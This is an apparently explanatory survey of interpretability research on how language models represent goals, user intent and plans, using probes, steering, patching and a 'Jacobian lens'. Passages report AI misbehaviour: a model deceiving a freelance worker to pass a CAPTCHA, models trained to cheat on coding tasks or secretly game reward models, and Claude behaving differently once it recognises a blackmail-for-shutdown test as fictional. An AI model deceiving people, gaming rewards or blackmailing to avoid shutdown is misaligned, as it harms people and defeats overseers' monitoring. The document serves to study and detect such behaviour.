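If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found a clear case of this in tasks that models learn from a few examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. The models have a representation of the concept that stays fairly stable whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. However, a different set of activations drives their performance, and that set changes with the format. A developer who used a probe to find the stable representation and then edited it would miss the activations that drive performance.

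A powerful probe can also work out an answer that the model never computed. For both reasons, researchers try to change activations as well as read them. They can add a chosen pattern to the activations during a run, which is called steering, or replace some activations with those from a different input, which is called patching. This is the same test as changing "Lisbon" to "Porto" in the booking agent's record, except that the experimenter first has to find which numbers represent Lisbon.

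### A goal square in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to read an agent's goal this way. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights, was told to walk to a goal square in a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one token for each cell, and reasoned before each move. The grids measured from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and ranged from open floors to mazes. On open floors, every move lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 66.6% of moves in the full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as drifting towards one corner.

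Arghal and colleagues then saved activations from just before the model began to reason. Their probe took these activations and a cell's coordinates, and labelled the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They repeated this for every cell to draw the map that the activations contained. A linear probe labelled only 39.1% of cells correctly on 11×11 grids, while a small neural network reached 75.7%, which suggests that the model doesn't store the map in a simple form. The probe recognised 83–99% of true goal cells, depending on grid size, but also labelled some neighbouring cells as goals. Its best guess at the goal's position was still less than two steps off, on average, on the largest grids.

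A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, because a decoder given its own earlier guesses could produce a sensible route without reading it from the activations. The best version got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from after it. But the earlier activations were better for predicting five or more moves in a row, though the decoder got all of the first five right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a route across a grid often repeats the same move.

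The probe's accuracy in reading the map also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the grid towards the next action. Another possibility is that the model has already written its route in its reasoning and can refer back to it. Either way, a monitor trained to find the goal at one point in a run may fail at another.

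On average, 57.9% of the agent's bad moves were good ones on the decoded map, so Arghal and colleagues attribute many failures to a mistaken picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. But averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and only 82.5% on the decoded one. If the agent steered by the decoded map, its moves should have fitted that map better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think the mismatch may come from forcing a blurred map to give one exact position for the agent and one for the goal.

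The researchers mostly failed to change the goal by patching in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the action. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. So the researchers could read the goal from the activations, but they didn't find a compact place where they could change it.

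The behavioural tests also showed that the agent was drawn to keys, which a probe for the goal square would have missed. In one version of the task, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs, though an agent with no interest in keys would also take that route some of the time. The agent also reached the goal less often when the key was present, in 71.4% of runs compared with 75.5% on identical grids without it.

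Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, the agent had something like a second goal that nobody assigned, which they noticed because they had put a key in the grid.

### Representing what the user wants without acting on it

In the grid world, the model was trying to reach the square that the probe was meant to detect. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) instead studies cases where a model represents the user's goal but doesn't serve it. For example, someone who shares a finished project may want recognition or criticism, and models often offer criticism either way.

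Kwon wrote pairs of messages with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The sentence before that ending expressed pride in one message and asked for blunt criticism in the other. The pairs covered 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent. Kwon trained a probe to distinguish the two intents from the activations just before the model's reply, and tested it on wordings left out of its training. A classifier that only counted words scored 48% on the same test, no better than chance. The probe scored 100% on all six models, which were small (at most 14 billion parameters) and came from four families. It scored 99% on two models that had only been pretrained, so later training as an assistant did not create the representation.

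In a harder version, the user never stated the preference. For example, a birthday present for a parent suggests that the user wants appreciation, while an item for a portfolio suggests that they want scrutiny. The probe was still 87–95% accurate, but counting words now reached 65%, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from vocabulary.

Kwon then measured how often each model replied to the proud messages without offering feedback, both with and without steering. Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to the activations at one layer, h ← h + αv, where v comes from a classifier that separates the two intents. The figures are percentages of 60 messages.

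| Model | Default | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

All six models represent the intent, but three often fail to act on it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe is already perfect at layer 24, yet steering has almost no effect there and only works completely at layer 28. Kwon concludes that the network represents the intent several layers before using it, but concedes that many features may show this pattern, including ones a model does act on.

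It is less clear what the steering vector does. Kwon compared it with 48 random vectors of the same size, and none had as strong an effect, although the best one came close on Qwen2.5-3B. Kwon also found that the vector points in a quite different direction from one that tracks whether a reply contains feedback, and argues that it therefore carries the user's intent and does not just suppress criticism. But when Kwon used it to steer replies to users who had asked for blunt criticism, the share who got any fell from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% on another. If the vector simply made the model act on what it knew about each user, the model would have kept criticising these users' work. For a separate contrast, between users who want support and users who want help, random vectors worked about as well as the learned one. On the original task, an ordinary instruction in the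 prompt reached 93%, nearly as good as steering.

The probing result is the stronger half of the study, and it matters for anyone who hopes to monitor agents. Information about what a user wants is closer to a belief than to an intention. If a probe found "the user wants to fly to Lisbon" in a booking agent's activations, that would show the agent had understood the request, but not that it was still working on it.

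### Reading words from the middle of a network

A probe can only detect what researchers have trained it to detect, using labeled examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method that needs no labels, called the Jacobian lens. It turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

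The last layer of a transformer is easy to read, because a fixed matrix W converts its activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier layers use a different format, so the lens first translates them. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The researchers measure how a small change to it would alter the final layer at the same position and at every later position t′. A table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers, is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand ordinary texts:

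- J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t
- lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h ) )

The second line multiplies the activations by J(ℓ), rescales them, and applies W as if they came from the last layer. Softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. Averaging over texts matters because a Jacobian from a single text would mix what an activation generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses it in that text. The researchers compute J(ℓ) only once for each layer, so each later reading takes little computation.

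When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the lens read "halfway" and "done" from its activations as it counted. Neither word was in the prompt or the answer. An agent has to track its progress to know when to stop, and a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program would store that progress among its beliefs.

The researchers also swapped words inside the network by exchanging the strengths of two words' vectors and leaving everything else alone. In one test, the model read that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and then had to choose A or B. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these words reversed the choice in both cases. Another prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from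 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. These results are much better causal evidence than the grid-world study provides, though the model finishes most of these tasks within a word or two.

Even so, a word can appear in the lens when the task does not depend on it. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever Anthropic's researchers asked the model to do. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They conclude that the words in the lens matter for reporting and flexible reasoning, but that well-practised skills can work without them.

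The lens also showed signs of aims that a model was not disclosing. One test used a model that researchers had taught to cheat on coding tasks, first by training it on invented documents about ways to cheat and then with reinforcement learning. The test applied the lens to 40 ordinary coding requests. At the start of the model's reply to a request for a program to check credit-card numbers, the top words included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", while a normal model's included "code" and "request". A second model had learned to please the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It believed that these reward models had odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens even when the question was 17 times 23. They never appeared in a normal model.

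These results are impressive because nothing in the prompts hinted at the hidden aim. But the researchers already knew what each model had learned and counted the words that matched. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice "bias" among "assistant", "chat" and "bot" and guess what it meant. In the cheating model, the suspicious words were also common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. The words may therefore partly reflect a subject that was common in the model's training data, and not only what it was about to do.

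The lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two separate words that a person has to put together. The lens also doesn't show how the words are related. If it listed "Lisbon", "flight" and "cancel" for the booking agent, the agent might be about to cancel the flight, or it might be checking whether the ticket allows cancellation. A goal is a state of affairs, which usually takes at least a sentence to describe. Anthropic's researchers do not claim that monitoring these words is enough to catch a misaligned model, partly because a harmful habit could become automatic and stop appearing among them.

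### Are these states intentions?

Propositional interpretability, a programme associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, tries to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that the card has expired or intending that the flight be booked. Friedman and Duede explain that the approach is appealing because people predict and influence one another by working out what others believe and want, and the same might work for language models.

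The first step is to show that a model's internal states represent anything at all. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. They treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question, which is sensible because models often represent something without acting on it. They admit that there is less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but point out that researchers have "perfect internal access" to models. Researchers can read all of a model's internal numbers, but the grid-world probes show that they are far from fully understanding what those numbers mean.

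*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes a limited kind of intention to GPT-4, based on a safety test. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and asked a freelance worker to solve it. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then deceived the worker. The deception served a goal that people had set, but the model adopted the subgoal of deceiving the worker without being told to.

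Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has examined whether anything inside a model qualifies as an intention. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, Williams distinguishes believing that there is beer in the fridge from intending to put some there, which changes what a person does until the beer is in. Friedman and Duede list the five features that Williams takes from Bratman's work and looks for in models:

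- **Direction.** The state has the function of making the world match its content.
- **Distance.** It can concern something that lies well in the future.
- **Abstraction.** More than one outcome could satisfy it.
- **Commitment.** It is stable, resists reconsideration and has to fit with other intentions.
- **Planning.** It is a central part of a wider system of plans.

Williams tests two candidates, function vectors and output features. Function vectors are patterns that make a model carry out a task it has seen in a few examples, and output features are patterns that directly raise or lower the probability of particular words. Williams finds that both plausibly have the first three features. The evidence for distance is limited because it covers only about ten tokens, while a booking agent may need to keep its goal for days. Opielka and colleagues have since weakened the case for abstraction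 in function vectors by finding that the vectors for the same concept are nearly unrelated when the question format changes.

Williams has the most doubts about commitment and planning. When a model writing a rhyme has settled on "hat" as its last word, the rejected alternative "cat" still influences the words leading up to it. An intention should rule out the rejected option. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they differ from human ones, and suggests in the podcast that the question may have no clear yes-or-no answer. For an engineer, commitment matters more than whether the states are called intentions, because an agent without it may drop a half-finished task when something else becomes more probable.

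Friedman and Duede think that Williams may be too quick to see a lack of commitment. People who commit to a plan often keep a second one in reserve and carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open. The influence of "cat" might reflect a fallback plan of this sort. The activations for one couplet can't show whether it does. We would have to see what the model does when "hat" is no longer possible, and whether it has good reasons for dropping the plan.

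They make the same objection to the whole approach. Psychological states differ in how they respond to changing circumstances, so a researcher has to vary the circumstances to tell them apart. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes, as when a builder assumes a beam is weak, to be safe, without believing it. A probe could easily respond to both. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience, that no one would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They therefore argue that researchers should begin with behaviour, changing a model's instructions, tools and conversation history, and use the results to decide what to look for inside the model. The useless key supports their view, because it took a change to the environment to reveal it, and a probe for the goal square would have kept detecting that square.

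The main reason to look beyond behaviour, given by Arghal and colleagues, is that a system with the wrong goal could behave well for as long as that was useful to it. Anthropic's researchers found a mild version of this in a fictional scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the scenario. When the researchers removed those words from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Friedman and Duede do not reject internal methods, and this case needed both kinds of evidence. The behavioural record was misleading without the lens, and the researchers could tell that the words affected behaviour only by counting blackmail attempts after removing them.

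## Plans formed inside the network before the text appears

Much of the evidence that a model's activations can contain a plan comes from poetry. A rhyming line must end on a suitable word, and a writer who doesn't think about that word until the end may find that nothing fits. A language model produces one token at a time, so it seems to be in this position at every line. Researchers have tested whether and how far ahead models prepare for the rhyme, and whether they prepare for anything else.

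### Why predicting one token can involve later ones

Training a network to predict the next token can reward it for anticipating later ones. Take the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose that 70% of such sentences continue with "an accountant", 20% with "a bookkeeper" and 10% with "a treasurer". The best prediction for the next word is then 70% "an" and 30% "a", and a model can only get this right if it takes the nouns into account. In general, the probability of a next token x is the total probability of all the continuations s that begin with it:

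- p(x | text so far) = Σ p(s | text so far), summed over every s that begins with x

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) starts from a theoretical result that training a model to predict the next token is equivalent to training it on whole sequences. But this result applies to an ideal predictor. A real network may approximate the sum over possible continuations with shortcuts, such as always preferring "a" to "an" because "a" is more common.

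A transformer's structure also allows it to prepare for later words. Attention lets the network use activations from earlier positions when it predicts a token. If it predicts the tenth word badly, the training algorithm also adjusts how it computes activations at the first nine positions. The network can therefore learn to compute something early that doesn't help predict the next word but helps several words later.

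Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest why the pressure to plan may still be weak. In pretraining the text is fixed, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" receives "an" as its next input anyway and never has to finish a sentence it began badly. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this correction, so Hanna and Ameisen think it may push models harder towards planning.

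*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning for a later word into two stages. In *forward planning*, the network represents a later target, such as a rhyme, at an earlier position. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to produce words that lead up to the target. For example, a person does both when they think of "night" and then write "in the" to lead up to it.

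Maar and colleagues call a plan "implicit" if it exists only in the activations and "explicit" if the model writes it out. "Explicit" has a different meaning in *explicit goal*, since an explicit goal can be stored in activations as well as in text.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025 Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could write such a line. It could improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last one, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" in advance and writing a line that can end with it.

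Anthropic's researchers expected improvisation. To check, they trained a second network to break the model's activations into *features*, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept, and traced which features strengthened which others. The trace showed a plan:

1. At the end of the first line, features for words that rhyme with "it" become active.
2. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, these activate features for the candidates "rabbit" and "habit".
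3. While the model writes the line, the "rabbit" features strengthen others associated with comparisons, which favour the words "like a".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features raise the probability of "rabbit" itself.

The researchers then changed the plan by suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line no longer contained the comparison, so the target had shaped the middle of the line as well as its last word. They also inserted a target that didn't rhyme. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With a feature for "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end on that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only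 at the line break.

This is good causal evidence for both stages of planning, though Anthropic found features for a planned word in only about half the poems it examined. Its tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan ahead. As Maar and colleagues point out, the evidence also comes from a small number of examples in one model whose weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

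### Testing the rhyme in other models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with public weights, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a much cheaper method. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in words like "trick" and lines ending in words like "rain". For each pair of families they computed a steering vector:

- v = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the original rhyme)

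They added v to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Without steering, for example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

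To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second lines on their own, removed the last word, and asked the model that had written each line to supply it. The prompt left out the first line, which sets the rhyme. Every model still produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the remaining words must have pointed towards the rhyme. Lines written under steering pointed towards the new rhyme about as well. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

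Their steering results are less conclusive than this suggests because they depend on where the steering is applied. Every model responded to steering on the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break, where Anthropic had found the plan in Claude. Steering on the last word could make the rest of the network process "trick" as if it were "rain". A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would then attend back to that word, rhyme with "rain", and pass the test without having planned.

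Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this problem using pairs of prompts that differed by one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran a model on the "fear" version, copied its activations at one position into the "fright" run, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of lines that switched rhyme when they copied the activations from every layer at that position.

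| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B moves the information that controls the rhyme from the last word to the line break, around layer 30 of its 62 layers. In the ten others, copying at the line break never switched more than 7% of the lines. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions. The estimates rest on only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large for that to matter much.

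In the largest model of each family, the activations at the line break predicted the eventual rhyme word well, yet Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B did not use that information. They relied on the last word of the first line throughout. A probe alone would have wrongly suggested that these two models used a plan formed at the line break.

### A stricter test of planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later and also causes it to produce a context in which that target fits. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* gives the same two-part definition. Their counterexample is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is only forward planning, because the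 model would have written "is" anyway.

They applied the definition to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The first task was to choose between "a" and "an" after descriptions of 458 professions and objects. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and it had features for words such as "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening the features fivefold made "an" more likely.

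A related task showed that the small models could work out a number but didn't use it early enough to choose the right verb. When asked how many dogs were left after some had gone, they could do the subtraction but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

With couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time but usually began the second line with little preparation. Partway through the line, features that detect its approaching end became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyme. Replacing the rhyme features there with those of another couplet made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen accept that these models plan forward.

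The researchers found little sign of backward planning. They took a line the model had written while steered toward the new rhyme, and the line it had written originally, and removed the last word of each. Still under steering, the model completed both lines with the new rhyme equally often. If it had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have completed that line with the rhyme more often.

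Maar and colleagues found backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen-3 models, which seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's results. The difference probably comes from their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have hidden any help from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed all other clues, which makes their test more sensitive, but a model could beat chance by preparing only a word or two in advance. Hanna and Ameisen also saw some preparation on that scale. When they added features for a single upcoming word to simple stories, the model sometimes produced a whole phrase, such as "in the night". The results are consistent if most of these models prepare for the end of a phrase but not for the end of a line.

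### Predicting the whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for plans that cover an entire answer. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, they trained probes on the activations just before a model's first token to predict six things about the response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining itself, whether its answer would be correct, and whether it would take the factually correct side on a disputed statement.

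The probes did better than guessing on all six, in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tested models of up to 72 billion parameters on story animals and answer length, and there the probes predicted better in the larger models of a family. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes'. A model's activations can therefore contain information about its answer that the model cannot report.

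Dong and colleagues call this planning but acknowledge they have not shown that the information influences the response. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that predictability is enough to show planning. If a model always continued with 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output several tokens ahead even though the model had planned nothing. Likewise, a probe that recognised questions calling for long answers would predict length fairly well.

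Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test with an added intervention. They gave a model the first sentence of a story and asked it to introduce an animal in the next one. They then replaced its activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one. The model's sentences also contained little wording that was specific to the animal. In one, a "small, curious fox" comes into a garage, but the same adjectives would fit a cat or a mouse.

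This doesn't completely rule out an early choice, because the researchers changed only one position and the model could still use the rest of the prompt. But the probes had been reading that position, and the information they detected there mostly did not determine the animal.

### How far ahead, and how many options

A planned rhyme or animal is a single target. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure more broadly how far ahead a network's computations reach and whether they include options the model doesn't take. Their planning experiments used small models, about the size of the smallest GPT-3, trained from scratch on artificial tasks.

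They first trained a separate network to compress large blocks of activations into a short list of codes. Then they measured how much the code for the prompt revealed about the code for each later token, using mutual information:

- I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

If two codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) · p(b), so the logarithm and the sum are both zero. The sum rises as particular codes occur together more often.

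On sentences from an artificial grammar, where each token depends mostly on its neighbours, the figure fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In the second task, finding a path through a network of points from a fixed start to a fixed goal, the information didn't fade in the same way. When a path had two points between the start and the goal, the activations for the prompt contained more information about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

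Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them. For the problems a model solved, the researchers measured how much its activations revealed about the correct route it did not take, relative to the decoy. One model had a ratio of 7.6 to 1 on short paths, where it solved 92% of problems, and 1.45 to 1 on longer paths, where it solved 60%. A second model, trained to predict several tokens at once, had a lower ratio on short paths (6.3 to 1) but a higher one on longer paths (1.8 to 1), where it solved 85% of problems.

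So the network distinguishes a usable alternative from a dead end even when it takes another route. This falls short of search, in which a system compares several sequences of actions and chooses one. Nobody has shown that these models compare the two routes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they did not intervene on the activations, so their results are open to the same doubt as probe results.

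*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures a related limit by performance alone. The task uses star-shaped graphs and gets harder one planning step at a time. A model has to work out the whole path in a single pass through the network, without writing intermediate steps, and it gets a learning signal only if it completes the strategy correctly. Models of various sizes, including large pretrained ones, discovered deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested. They still fell far short of small transformers trained on gradually harder problems, and those transformers could plan at least 15 steps almost perfectly. The transformer's design therefore allows far more planning in one pass than these models learn on their own.

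### Measuring the state before the first word

*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) proposes a general way to study a model just before it begins to answer. Vera calls the activations at the last token of the prompt an "intention state". Many replies are possible from that state, and producing one "collapses" it and loses some of the information. Vera does not claim that models have intentions in a conscious sense. The term also leaves out the commitment that Bratman requires for an intention, because any prompt produces such a state.

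Vera measures the state in three ways:

- **Entropy** is the model's uncertainty about its first token, H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v). Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit.
- **Effective dimensionality** estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in from one question to the next.
- **Recoverability** is how well a linear probe can predict from the activations whether the answer will be correct.

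The most detailed results come from testing Mistral-7B, a small model, on 200 school maths problems. Asking it to reason step by step, instead of answering at once, raised accuracy from 5.5% to 53% and cut the entropy from 1.42 to 0.37 bits. But under either instruction, entropy barely correlated with whether an answer was right (about 0.06). The prompts also ended differently, one with "Answer:" and the other with "Solution:", so the drop in entropy may mean only that worked solutions tend to open with the same few words.

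Dimensionality gave mixed results. It was higher with step-by-step reasoning when Vera combined five layers, but lower within each layer. The probe did somewhat better. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe ranked the right one higher about 65% of the time when the model reasoned step by step, but it did no better than chance when the model answered directly.

Vera thinks this suggests that the activations contain knowledge missing from the answer. A simpler explanation is that some problems are easier than others and the probe partly detects which. Predicting that a model will get a sum wrong is much easier than knowing the correct total.

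Vera then compared three small models on three benchmarks. Step-by-step instructions raised all three models' scores on school maths problems, but on multiple-choice maths questions some models improved a great deal and others got much worse. All three did worse with the instructions on multiple-choice science questions. The instructions lowered Mistral's entropy and raised Llama's, compared with direct answering. These measures take little compute, but so far none of them reliably predicts how well a model will do or identifies what it is trying to achieve.

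### From a rhyme to a task

In the poems where Anthropic found a planned word, the word met three of the conditions for an explicit goal: the researchers could read it, they could replace it, and replacing it changed what the model wrote. A planned rhyme does not have to last long. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, whereas a goal such as booking a flight may have to last for hours.

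A plan in the activations also depends on the text that produced it. A transformer with fixed weights computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, apart from small rounding differences. When a harness shortens a long conversation or restarts an agent from a saved record, the plan survives only if the remaining text leads the network to form it again. If a task outlasts one context, its goal is more likely to persist if it is written in the text.

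The rhyming model can also reach its target easily because it writes every word leading up to it. An agent booking a flight has to keep its goal while events outside its control change the plan. The couplet experiments did not test whether a model returns to its target after an interruption, or gives it up when the user no longer wants it, so a model that plans rhymes well could still lose track of the booking.

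Hanna and Ameisen studied planning partly because a model that could plan well without writing anything down might pursue an aim that people would not see in its written reasoning. They found little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but planning increased with size. All the models in these experiments are much weaker than those that developers now run as agents, so the results are poor evidence that the newer models plan as little.

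## Networks trained to set and follow internal subgoals

Claude learned through ordinary training to settle on a rhyme such as "rabbit" before writing a line of verse, without engineers adding a component for it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a component for subgoals to small networks that move an agent around a simple world. The component sets a subgoal inside the network, holds it for many steps and replaces it once the agent reaches it. The Google researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the choice of subgoals instead of the choice of individual moves.

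### Actions that last for many steps

Reinforcement learning on a language model normally treats each token as a separate action. This works badly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, because the algorithm has almost no successful attempts to learn from.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds longer actions, known as *options*. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an option has three parts:

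- An initiation condition I(s) determines whether the option can start in state s.
- A policy π(s) picks each small action while the option runs.
- A termination condition β(s) determines whether the option ends in state s.

"Walk to the station" is an example of an option. A person can start it anywhere in town, it determines every turn on the way, and it ends at the station. Someone planning a journey can combine it with "take the train to the airport" without thinking about each step.

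Planning with subgoals can greatly reduce the number of sequences an agent has to consider. An agent that takes 30 steps, each in one of four directions, has 4³⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁸. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30 million years. If the task consists of three visits, each to one of five places, and the agent can already walk to all five, it has only 5³ = 125 sequences to consider, which would take an eighth of a second at the same rate.

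This arithmetic holds only if the agent already has the options, and getting them is the difficult part. Kobayashi and colleagues note that algorithms for learning options directly from reward tend to fail in practice, often because the options they learn are useless. The researchers instead looked for options in a network that had learned to imitate other agents.

### Subgoals in a network that predicts moves

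One of the two test worlds is a 7×7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells. The agent has to step on colours in a set order within 100 moves, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. It gets a reward of 1 only for completing the whole sequence. In the other world, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant does a similar task on a 4×4 grid with four colours. The network sets the force at each of the ant's eight joints, so it has to control walking as well as navigation.

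The researchers first collected records of expert agents doing tasks like these. The records showed what an agent saw and did at each step, but not its goal or reward. The researchers then trained small networks from scratch to predict the next action and, as a side task, the next observation. They used a six-layer transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant.

In the grid world's training tasks, the colours always came in fixed pairs, so there were four subgoals, one for each pair. Each training task chained three subgoals. The test task chained six, and none of its transitions between subgoals had appeared in training.

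A linear probe could partly identify an agent's current subgoal from the network's activations. Its accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent's first few steps towards red may also be steps towards green. The probe became more confident in the correct subgoal as the agent kept moving.

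To find out whether they could control the agent through these activations, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a controller at one layer. The controller is a matrix U, which changes the activations e:

- e ← e + Ue

This change depends on the current activations, unlike the fixed vector in ordinary steering. As a simplified example, suppose e has two numbers, which measure how strongly the network predicts that the agent will head for red and for blue. If e = (0.8, 0.1), a matrix U that moves the red value to blue gives Ue = (−0.8, 0.8), and adding this to e gives new activations of (0, 0.9). If the network already predicted blue, with e = (0, 0.9), the same matrix would change nothing. The real activations have 256 numbers, and training finds the matrix.

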